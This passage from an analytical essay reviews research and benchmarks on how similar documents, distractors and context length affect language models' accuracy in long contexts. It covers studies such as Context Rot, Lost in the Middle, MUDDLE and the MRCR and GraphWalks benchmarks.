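*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) avoids the ambiguity by using distractors that a careful reader can rule out. The report covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one test, a long text contains the best writing advice the narrator received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The four distractors are a professor's best advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice that the narrator no longer considers the best.

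One distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. Distractors did more harm in longer texts, and some did much more harm than others. Because each question had one right answer, this is better evidence of interference than Liu's test with rival codes. But the test used only two questions, each with four hand-written distractors.

Accuracy also fell with length when no distractors were added, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to length alone. But some of their filler was related to the questions, because they chose questions about the most common themes in the collection. For example, they asked about writing advice in a set of essays, so a longer text would contain more passages about writing. They made sure that none of the closest passages answered the question, but such passages can still be distractors. Models did better in the essays when the hidden sentence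 was about an unrelated topic, though the topic hardly mattered in a collection of research papers.

Another experiment compared coherent texts with versions whose sentences had been shuffled. All 18 models found the answer more often in the shuffled versions. Shuffling changes neither the number of tokens nor the number of similar sentences, so a capacity limit or interference could explain this only with further assumptions. Hong and colleagues do not explain the result.

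The type of error also depended on the model family. When unsure, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The same distractors can therefore cause missing answers in one model and intrusions in another.

All three researchers work at Chroma, which makes a database for retrieving the passages a model needs. The company benefits if people believe long contexts work badly. It published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

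### Same length, different mix

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the context at 128,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 passages, and varied how much of it consisted of distractors. One Wikipedia passage contained the answer to a question. The others were either distractors, which were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, or filler, which was random passages or one repeated sentence.

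In all three models described in detail, the largest with 80 billion parameters, accuracy fell steeply as the share of distractors rose from zero to 10 percent, then slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10 percent caused 58 percent of the total loss in accuracy. But the "first drop" in the title is larger than it sounds, because 10 percent of such a context is about 100 passages.

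The attention scores may explain why the curve flattens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token in a distractor had on average about 340 times the weight of a token in the repeated sentence. If distractors made up 10 percent of the mix, they would take about 97 percent of the attention outside the evidence and the prompt. Adding more would then mostly take attention from other distractors. Making the model's attention sharper lowered accuracy at every mix, probably because the model was trained without that change.

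Gao and colleagues then removed passages instead of replacing them, and these results support length as the explanation. In one series, the context started at 131,000 tokens, and they removed only random passages, leaving about 26,000 tokens of distractors in throughout. Accuracy still rose as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, about as much as when they removed distractors instead. Removing distractors was clearly better only near the end, at 27,000 tokens.

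This is probably the best evidence in these studies that length itself does harm, because the number of competing passages stayed the same while the rest of the text shrank. The models tested had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the lengths went up to the maximum that Llama 3.1 8B can take in. Random passages may also compete more than a repeated sentence does. Another series removed both kinds of passage in proportion, which cut the distractors to a fifth of their original number, so it is weaker evidence about length than Gao and colleagues suggest.

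In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with about 1,500 tokens. They gave two small models 20 passages of 50 words each, one with the answer and 19 that a search engine ranked most similar to the question. In the control, they replaced 15 of the 19 with passages the search engine ranked far lower. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

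| Model | Answer passage only | With 19 similar passages | With 4 similar and 15 dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing most of the similar passages recovered about a fifth of the loss. The rest could come from length, from having to choose among 20 passages, or from the four similar passages that remained. If a few distractors cause most of the loss, as Gao and colleagues found, those four could account for much of what was left. A control with no similar passages would have shown whether they did. With 80-word passages, exact answers did not recover, but the 19 similar passages had lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

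Newer models seem to lose less accuracy. *MUDDLE* (2026) compares on-topic documents with random documents of the same length, at two lengths. It reports that random documents barely lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy. On-topic documents did more harm at both lengths, but that harm was still small. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered questions about long texts before and after unneeded text was removed. Removing it never hurt performance, and on a test of simple reasoning it significantly helped the smaller Claude models when only a quarter of the text remained. The study also cut text from the middle regardless of its content. This usually deleted the answer, so tests that shorten a text this way can make a long context look better than it is.

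*Back to the Question* (2026) separated the effects of length and content by replacing distracting images with black ones of the same size, which kept the number of tokens the same. Averaged over several tests, the content of the images accounted for 69 to 81 percent of the loss in three models, leaving 19 to 31 percent for length. Black images may have side effects of their own, as blank space does, so the true share due to length could be smaller.

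### Documents that take up no context

Documents can interfere with each other even when they don't lengthen the context. Doc-to-LoRA converts a document into a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and installs the adapter in a model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having its text in the context. To install several documents, the method adds their adapters together.

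In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) asked questions about one document while adding up to 15 others from unrelated articles. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Documents | Text in the context | Added weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.445 |
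| 8 | 0.849 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 0.825 | 0.026 |

In the tests with added weights, neither context length nor similar topics can have caused the collapse, because the context contained only the question and the other documents were unrelated. Each adapter changes how the model processes every question, including questions about other documents, so the documents interfere with one another much as items in an associative memory do. Part of the harm came from the size of the combined change, since scaling the adapters down raised the score with 16 documents from 0.026 to 0.229.

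The model confused facts within a document even when only one document was installed. Of 65 wrong answers to questions that it could answer from the text, 46 percent matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. When the model had no access to the document, 10 percent of its wrong answers matched the answer to a different question.

When the model received the same 16 documents as text, its score fell by only about 5 points, which suggests that attention is fairly good at keeping unrelated documents apart. Derehag, whose company Midbrain builds memory systems for AI agents, also tested stored notes about users with a different model, Qwen3-4B. It chose the right answer out of four 39 percent of the time, whether it received the notes as text or as a single adapter made from all of them. When each note had its own adapter and the method added the adapters together, accuracy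 fell to 27 percent, barely better than guessing.

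## Answering questions from several documents

Real documents overlap less neatly than the invented codes and word lists used in artificial tests. Two annual reports can share most of their vocabulary, though only one gives the figure for the year in question. In tests with real documents, recent models lose less accuracy than the artificial tests might suggest, but similar documents still tend to reduce accuracy more than the same amount of unrelated text.

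### Lost in the Middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were those that a search system ranked as most relevant among passages without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

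| Passages in the context | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 48.3 |
| Only the one with the answer | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| 20, answer in the first | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| 20, answer in the tenth | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| 20, answer in the last | 63.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was more accurate when the answer was in one of the first or last passages than when it was in the middle. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did worse than it did with no passages.

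The paper became famous for this effect of position, but Claude's accuracy varied by only about 4 points depending on where the answer was. Adding the other 19 passages lowered its accuracy by 16 points, even with the answer in the best position.

Those 19 passages added both length and competition, so the main experiment doesn't show which one lowered performance. In a variant, Liu and colleagues replaced them with random Wikipedia passages, and every model did better. Part of the loss therefore came from the content of the passages. The models still had trouble using their whole context, which suggests that similar text isn't the only cause of position effects.

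### Position in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design with newer models and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The average gap across eight models was 3.1 points. Most models still showed a faint U-shape, and the gaps were often larger in Arabic and Spanish. When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, position mattered less.

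However, this version is easier than the original, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 passages at random. The gap for GPT-5.2 is also only about ten questions, so it could be chance. Position can still matter a lot in harder tasks, such as the unsolved mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues gave to newer models.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested five arrangements of the top five search results in ordinary search-based question answering. These included random order and orders designed to put the best passages where the model uses them best. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3 and 75.5 percent with every arrangement. They argue that a favored position makes the model rely more on whatever passage is in it. The top results include both the evidence and the most misleading passages, so moving them to better positions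 increases the influence of both.

### More documents at the same length

Most tests that add documents also add text. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length the same. Each question required facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. One, for example, asked for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Each question started with 10 or 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors on related topics. The researchers then removed distractors step by step and extended the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the evidence in about the same position.

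This helps distinguish interference from a capacity limit, because if only the amount of text mattered, scores would not change with the number of documents. Most models scored better with the fewest documents, by 5 to 10 percent on one set of questions and 10 to 20 percent on the other. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B got worse with more documents, and so did their smaller versions, though by less. Qwen2.5 did about equally well with any number of documents.

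The most detailed figures are for Llama 3.1 70B, on the set with up to 20 documents. Scores again measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Tokens of text | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

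The score falls by 2 to 9 points from left to right, although the length hardly changes. The score also falls from top to bottom, but the rows contain different questions, and those with longer texts may be harder.

GPT-4o scored only 0.20 on one set even when it received nothing but the evidence, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.65. Competing documents can't explain GPT-4o's low score, because there were none. Levy and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits. GPT-4o may also have declared questions unanswerable too often, which the instructions allowed.

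The experiment shows that length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that the number of documents is the cause. The removed distractors were paragraphs chosen for their relation to the question, while the replacement text merely came from the same page as another paragraph, so it was probably less misleading on average. In the version with the fewest documents, every document also contained evidence, so the model no longer had to select which ones to use.

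As the number of random distractors grew, the large models improved on one set of questions and got much worse on the other. The distractors' similarity to the question doesn't explain either change.

### Whole reports in the context

The paragraphs in these tests are much shorter than the files that people upload. *MUDDLE* uses whole papers, product manuals, financial reports and court filings. It has 270 questions about 85 source documents, and people wrote both the questions and the reference answers. For each question, a model receives the source document either alone or with two or four other documents, which are either similar to it or random.

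The researchers found the similar documents by searching for the source's title or keywords. A language model and then a human reviewer screened the results, keeping only documents on the same subject that didn't contain the answer. The random documents for each question came from the similar documents for other questions. Documents of both kinds were 10 to 40 pages long. With four added documents, the median context had about 360,000 to 380,000 characters, or very roughly 90,000 tokens.

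The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

| Context | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| With 2 random documents | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| With 2 similar documents | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| With 4 random documents | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| With 4 similar documents | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source alone, as page images | 80.4 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
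| Source alone, as a PDF file | 80.4 | 77.8 | 66.7 |

GPT-5 mini's results give the clearest support for interference. Similar documents lowered its score by 3 points more than random ones did when there were two documents, and by 4 points more when there were four. The difference is statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results are combined. Gemini scored about the same with similar and random documents, and did slightly better with similar ones when there were four. Grok's score fell more with similar documents than with random ones only when there were four.

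The contexts with similar documents were about 11 percent longer, in characters, than those with random ones when two documents were added, and 6 percent longer when four were. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the difference in length between similar and random contexts would account for less than half a point, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

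These losses may be smaller than those the buyer's contracts would produce. To keep out near-duplicates, the researchers excluded any document that shared too many words with the source. That rule would probably have excluded a contract written from the same template as the source.

Some of the loss may instead come from unclear questions. People wrote each question for a single document, so "the report" could become ambiguous when the context contains three.

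*MUDDLE* compared text with page images only when models received the source without distractors. All three models did better with images than with extracted text, perhaps because the conversion to text dropped figures and layout. Grok's low score for PDF files isn't comparable, because Grok can't read them directly and received text that another program had extracted. A source and its distractors together often exceeded the providers' limits on images and file size, so *MUDDLE* can't show whether similar documents do as much harm when a model sees them as pages. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested evidence as images among distractors and found that the position of the evidence affected the results there too.

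### Finding the evidence and using it

A system can give a wrong answer because it never found the evidence or because it found the evidence and used it badly. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these two failures separately in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*. They collected 160,280 documents, totaling 326 million tokens, and wrote 483 questions that each require one or more of the documents to answer.

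Many of the other documents are near misses, with the right topic but the wrong company, year or number. For each question, the researchers searched for the most similar documents and had a language model check them. If a document contradicted the answer, they discarded the question. If a document supported the answer, they added it to the evidence. Discarding contradicted questions avoids the unanswerable questions that weakened the secret-code test, but it also means the benchmark barely tests contradictions.

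The table compares Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the search system that found the most evidence, with two language models that received the entire collection as context. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. A dash means that no figure was published for that size or that the model couldn't take in that much text.

| Tokens in the collection | Needed documents in the top ten results | Questions with all needed documents in the top ten | Gemini 3 Pro, answer quality | Grok 4.1 Fast, answer quality |
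|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 93.0% | 80.0% | 3.55 | 3.45 |
| 256,000 | – | – | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| 512,000 | 92.8% | 78.8% | – | – |
| 1 million | – | – | 3.28 | 3.01 |
| 30 million | 83.1% | 58.5% | – | – |
| 326 million | 68.2% | 30.4% | – | – |

(The third column covers only questions that need several documents.)

The search results are a nearly pure case of competition between documents. This kind of search system scores each document separately, so adding documents can't change the score of the right one. The right document drops out of the top ten only when others outrank it. With the largest collection, this happened so often that the system found all the relevant documents for fewer than a third of the questions that required several.

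Lin and colleagues conclude that telling similar documents apart is the main difficulty, more than length. Their results support this for search in a very large collection. For the language models, I think it is at least as plausible that length is the greater difficulty.

Between 64,000 and 512,000 tokens, the share of needed documents in the top ten hardly changed, so the added text contained few documents similar enough to outrank the evidence. Yet Gemini's answers were already slightly worse by 256,000 tokens. To reach one million, the researchers added a random sample of about 0.15 percent of the remaining documents, which probably included few near misses for any given question. The drop from 3.55 to 3.28 may therefore be due more to length than to similarity. The drop is also small, equivalent to losing one point on about a quarter of the questions.

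The benchmark also does not separate finding evidence from using it within a single model. The search systems only found documents, while the language models had to find the evidence and use it in one step, so a model that gave a poor answer may have failed at either task.

### Which passages mislead most

Some irrelevant passages are much more likely than others to mislead a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measure this in *The Distracting Effect* by giving a model a question and one passage that doesn't answer it, and telling the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. If a model were given only the second contract and stated a notice period for the third supplier 70 percent of the time, that contract would have a distracting effect of 0.7.

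They also had a language model write four types of misleading passage. In terms of the contracts, these would be:

- a clause on a closely related matter, such as another supplier's notice period
- a hypothetical, such as what the notice period would be if the buyer renewed
- a denial, such as "contrary to what many staff believe, the period is not 60 days"
- an uncertain statement, such as "the period may be 60 days"

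Among real search results, the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting. Re-ranking the results with a second program made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Evidently, irrelevant passages that a good search system ranks highly are also likely to mislead the model that reads them.

Cuconasu and colleagues used this measure to compare contexts of five passages, one of which contained the answer. When they replaced a weak distractor with a strong one, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, depending on the positions of the distractor and the answer passage. Moving the answer passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by less than 4 points. For over 60 percent of questions, the top ten results from their better search systems included at least one strong distractor.

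Because the number of passages stayed the same, this is good evidence of interference in realistic conditions. But it doesn't show which property of a text causes the interference, because the researchers chose strong distractors by how often they misled a model, rather than by an independent measure of similarity.

Ghaffari and colleagues chose in advance which property the records would share, comparing records in the same format with records that had the same surname. The comparison needs repeating because 35.4 percent of their calls to Claude failed. If calls failed more often on the hardest cases, Claude's real accuracy was lower than the published figures.

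### Documents that contradict each other

Contradictory documents put conflicting answers to the same question in the context. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), one wrong passage among three made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 give more wrong answers. The models also expressed more confidence in those answers as the share of wrong passages grew, so users can't rely on a hesitant tone to warn them of errors.

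How much an error in retrieved text affects a model's answers depends on the kind of error. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 exam questions with retrieved text that was either accurate or damaged. With accurate text, all five scored between 98.6 and 100 percent. Changes to the text's meaning overturned 25 to 72 percent of the answers that a model had got right with accurate text, while changes that only made the text less useful overturned fewer than 10 percent. Moderate contradictions sometimes did more damage than obvious ones. By analogy, an email that gives the third contract's notice period as 45 days might do more damage than one that gives it as 45 years.

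A different benchmark with almost the same name, *RAG-Stress* (2026), changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a specific wrong answer. It then counted how often models that knew the right answer adopted the wrong one. Across fifteen systems, the altered passage misled models most when it was at the end, less at the beginning and least in the middle. Models adopted the wrong answer more often under strict instructions to follow the documents than under softer instructions.

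That last result isn't necessarily a fault. A model that repeats an altered passage reports the document accurately even if the passage is false, and a buyer who asks about a contract wants to know what the contract says. No model could know the third contract's notice period from training, so strict instructions are probably sensible there. But they don't settle which of two uploaded documents the model should follow.

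*IRB* (2026) reports better results for newer models. When the search put all the right documents in the top five, every model tested did well, and models that reason before answering made fewer mistakes when the search returned the wrong documents. The paper concludes that better search would help more than better reading. This agrees with the near-perfect scores on accurate text in *RAGStress*, but models begin to have difficulty when the search returns a plausible wrong document.

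### Wrong sources, wrong citations and blends

Suppose the buyer asks for the third contract's notice terms, which are 90 days by registered mail, and wants a reference to the contract. The second contract requires 60 days by email. The assistant could mix up the two in three ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong source | "60 days by email" |
| Wrong citation | "90 days by registered mail", with a reference to the second contract |
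| Blend | "60 days by registered mail" |

The blend may be the hardest error to notice, because each half looks right when the buyer checks it against the file it came from, even though no document contains the combined statement.

Only the wrong-source error has anything like a measured rate. The best figure is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that this error accounted for 76 percent of the wrong answers to mathematics problems in the middle of the context. Because this is a share of wrong answers only, it doesn't show how often a user would encounter the error.

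The evidence for real documents is thinner. *Found in the Middle* (2024) examined wrong answers from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, when the evidence was in the tenth passage. These answers were strongly biased toward the first passage. Li and colleagues classified 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better when it reasoned at length. Without that reasoning, the model failed to compare conflicting passages in 38 percent of cases, and in 28 percent it cited passages but missed the most relevant one. They selected cases in which reasoning helped, so the percentages don't describe the model's errors in general.

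The usual scoring methods can't detect wrong citations or blends. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, so "60 or 90 days" would pass. Levy and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, and a blend shares many words with the right answer. The graders in *MUDDLE* and in Lin and colleagues' benchmark were given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the documents. They would probably mark many blends wrong, but couldn't identify them as blends.

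None of these experiments tests summaries of several documents, where blending is probably a greater risk because a summary has to attach dozens of facts to the right documents, while a short answer may need only one fact. Researchers could measure all three errors by giving every document distinctive details and asking for a citation with each statement. They could then trace each detail in the answer to the document it came from.

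### Documents that arrive together

Nearly all these tests put the documents in one message, followed by the question. The buyer instead uploads one contract, asks about it, gets an answer and uploads the next. Single-message tests can measure competition between the documents, but they leave out the earlier answers, which may also compete.

It also rarely shows whether an earlier document does more harm than a later one. The published scores of Cuconasu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. With a strong distractor in third place, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points when the evidence came before the distractor and 6.8 points when it came after. This would fit slightly stronger proactive interference, but a difference of 1.4 points on 1,500 questions could be due to chance.

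Liu and colleagues normally listed distractors from most to least relevant, so the one most likely to mislead the model came early. When they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, accuracy rose slightly for evidence in the middle and at the end. Early distractors may therefore have lowered accuracy, although the new instructions could also explain the improvement. In *RAG-Stress*, by contrast, altered passages misled models most when they came at the end.

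Even a clear effect of order within one message might not carry over to a chat. In Liu and colleagues' tests, putting the question both before and after the material made lookups in long lists of random codes nearly perfect, but barely changed the results with real passages. In the buyer's chat, the first contract comes before the question about it, and the later contracts come after that question. If the buyer returns to the first contract at the end, the context will include the earlier question and answer about it, which could help the model find the clause or lead it to repeat an earlier mistake.

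## What long-context benchmarks measure

AI companies mostly report how well their models handle long texts as scores on a few standard benchmarks. These tests use up to a million tokens, far more than most of the experiments described so far, and the companies run them on their newest models. But the tests differ in how much of the text could be mistaken for the evidence the model needs, so a high score doesn't always mean a model can keep similar documents apart.

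| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Competing material | What grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Find one sentence in unrelated text | Almost none | Filler |
| NoLiMa | Find one sentence that shares no key words with the question | Almost none | Filler |
| GraphWalks | Follow links through a long list | Many lines in the same format | The list to search |
| MRCR | Return one of several replies to the same request | Up to seven near-copies of the right reply | The rest of the conversation |

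### Finding one sentence

In a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, researchers put one sentence, the needle, into a long text about other things and then ask a model about that sentence. The original version used essays by the programmer Paul Graham as the haystack. Hong and colleagues point out that the question shares words with the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words. Many models have near-perfect scores, which is evidence against a strict capacity limit for looking up a single fact. But the test can't measure interference, because the haystack contains no similar sentence that a model could confuse with the needle.

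NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the sentence needed to answer it. In one item, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores drop significantly with longer texts, even when the text contains no competing answer.

The attention formula suggests why a weak match with the question may do little harm in a short text but a lot in a long one. In the earlier example, the right clause got 96 percent of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens and 69 percent among 10,000. If a weaker match lowered the clause's score from 10 to 8, those shares would fall to 75 and 23 percent.

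About 72 percent of NoLiMa's items also require outside knowledge, so it doesn't test this idea in isolation. Hong and colleagues therefore wrote eight needles for each of two questions. All eight answered the question, but some resembled its wording more than others. In short texts, the better models found even the needles with the weakest resemblance. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the others. The needle's position made no notable difference.

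A buyer who asks "how soon could we leave this deal?" gives the model a weaker cue than one who asks for the notice period. In a long chat, the weaker cue could make the answer harder to find, even if there is only one contract.

### Following links through a list

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the context with links between items whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. A tiny version might contain six links:

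`3f → a8, 3f → 91, a8 → c4, 91 → c4, 91 → 0d, e7 → 91`

Some questions ask for an item's *parents*, the items that link to it. The parents of 91 are 3f and e7. Others require a *breadth-first search*, which finds every item a given number of steps from a starting point. The items two steps from 3f are c4 and 0d.

The F1 score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model lists. If a model answered only "c4", its F1 would be 0.67. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two corrections to the benchmark. The original question could mean items exactly two steps away or items up to two steps away. A model that assumed the second meaning would add a8 and 91, and its F1 would again be 0.67. The original scoring also gave zero to a model that correctly answered that an item had no parents.

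Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Task | Set of problems | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents | 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
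| Breadth-first search | 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Between the shorter and longer sets, Mythos 5 lost about 2 points on the parents task and 12 on breadth-first search. It could evidently find individual links in a very long list, so most of its difficulty came from chaining them together. Even at 256,000 tokens, where it made almost no mistakes on the parents task, it lost 9 points on the search. Mythos Preview shows a similar pattern, but when the text grew, Opus 4.8 lost roughly 17 points on each task and GPT-5.5 lost roughly 30.

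The gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 may be partly due to scoring, because the GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI and may not include Anthropic's corrections. If one item in twenty had no parents, a perfect model would lose 5 points under the original rule. Outsiders can't easily check the million-token results, because those problems exceed the limit of Anthropic's public API.

The lines in GraphWalks are somewhat easy to confuse because they all have the same format. But each item has its own name, so a model that reads the names correctly doesn't have to choose between near-copies. Hong and colleagues note that a longer text also means a larger graph, which makes the problem itself harder.

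### A short MRCR item

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can reproduce one particular reply from a long, artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. A typical final request is "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", according to *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page of scores on LLM Stats.

Suppose the user has asked for five texts in this order: a poem about tapirs, a story about tapirs, a poem about herons, another poem about tapirs, and a third. The right answer is the fourth text, which is the second poem about tapirs. Each wrong answer suggests a different failure.

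| What the model returns | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The first tapir poem | An earlier near-copy intruded (proactive interference) |
| The third tapir poem | A later near-copy intruded (retroactive interference) |
| The heron poem | The model counted poems and ignored the subject |
| The tapir story | The model counted texts about tapirs and ignored the form |
| Lines from two tapir poems | The model blended two replies |
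| A new poem | The model lost the text, or didn't look for it |

This benchmark comes closest of the four to testing interference. The competing tapir poems match the request in everything except their position in the sequence, so a model can't find the right one by matching words alone. Each item has exactly one right answer, whereas a text in the secret-code experiment could contain several codes for the same river. The competing texts are the assistant's own earlier replies, which most tests with documents leave out.

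MRCR is in one way easier than a test that asks for the latest of many updated values, because a model can identify the second poem as soon as it appears.

Developers usually publish only an average score, though, which omits most of what the table above could show. An average of 74 percent could come from a model that often returns the first poem or from one that invents new poems.

### How scores have risen

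The hardest common version, MRCR v2 with eight needles, has eight identical requests in each conversation. In the table below, the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The other scores are secondhand and less certain. Those at 256,000 tokens come from *Opus 4.7 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi, and those for longer texts come from the websites CodingFleet and Aigazine and from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 comparison.

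| Model | 256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | Up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model | – | – | about 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | 76 or 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | – | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would score about 12.5 percent, or somewhat more if partial matches earned credit. The earlier Claude model scored barely above that. Within about a year, the best score rose from near that level to almost perfect.

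Scores rose unevenly. Opus 4.7 did much worse than its direct predecessor, Opus 4.6. As thezvi understands it, Opus 4.6 scored high by using a very large reasoning budget before answering, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 at the longest lengths, and then Astra removed most of the remaining errors.

Context window size doesn't explain these differences. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 can all take in about a million tokens, yet one scored more than twice as high as the other two.

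### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra almost always returned the right one of eight near-identical requests, in conversations longer than most people will ever have with an assistant. After these results came out, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" an ongoing challenge. At the least, the results show that near-copies don't inevitably cause heavy losses in language models.

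These results don't show that near-copies no longer compete for Astra's attention. A model that reasons before answering could list all the tapir poems, number them, and copy the right one. It could then answer correctly even if the poems still competed, much as a person might reread three contracts instead of relying on memory. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, if thezvi is right about its cause. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a quick answer may get worse results.

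The request in MRCR is also unusually precise. It gives the form, subject and number of the text, while a buyer who has just uploaded a file may only ask "what's the notice period?" The model must then work out which contract the buyer means before looking for the clause. In MRCR, once the model has found the right poem, it only has to copy it. It doesn't have to combine the poem with other texts or decide whether a later document replaces it, so the benchmark reveals little about whether a model would blend details from different contracts when summarizing three of them.

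Developers also know the test well and can generate any number of similar conversations to train on. That could teach a model to count repeated requests without making it better at keeping files apart. Nothing on OpenAI's page suggests that the company did this. OpenAI describes training Astra to use only the relevant context in its outputs, which might also help with real documents.

### Is MRCR worth reporting?

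Anthropic has been phasing out MRCR and gave two reasons around the release of Opus 4.7: the test uses many distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts, and Anthropic cares more about applying information than retrieving it. Anthropic considered GraphWalks a better signal of applied reasoning.

Some evidence supports this view. A user quoted by thezvi found Opus 4.7 much better than Opus 4.6 at coding with long contexts, and worked with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without trouble. If MRCR predicted such work well, the user should have noticed a steep decline. But this is one person's impression, and a code project may contain few near-copies.

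The reasons are also convenient for Anthropic, since Opus 4.7 had just scored poorly on MRCR. In its defense, Anthropic had already left MRCR out of its report on Mythos Preview, and it still published the poor scores for Opus 4.7.

Few conversations contain eight requests for the same poem, so the claim that people don't use long contexts this way is partly right. But people often ask for several versions of an email and then want to go back to the second, and contracts from one template accumulate similarly. GraphWalks isn't a realistic alternative either, because people don't generally ask an assistant to trace links between random strings.

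MRCR and GraphWalks can rank models in opposite orders. At the longest lengths, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 on MRCR and Opus 4.7 scored 32.2. On the breadth-first search in GraphWalks, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4. Differences in scoring could explain some of this, but probably not a reversal this large. The two tests don't seem to measure a single ability to handle long contexts.

MRCR is probably the more useful of the two for someone who works with many similar files. A low score means a model may confuse texts even when told exactly which one to use. A high score is weaker evidence that the model will keep them straight in practice, because real requests are less exact and real documents take more interpretation.

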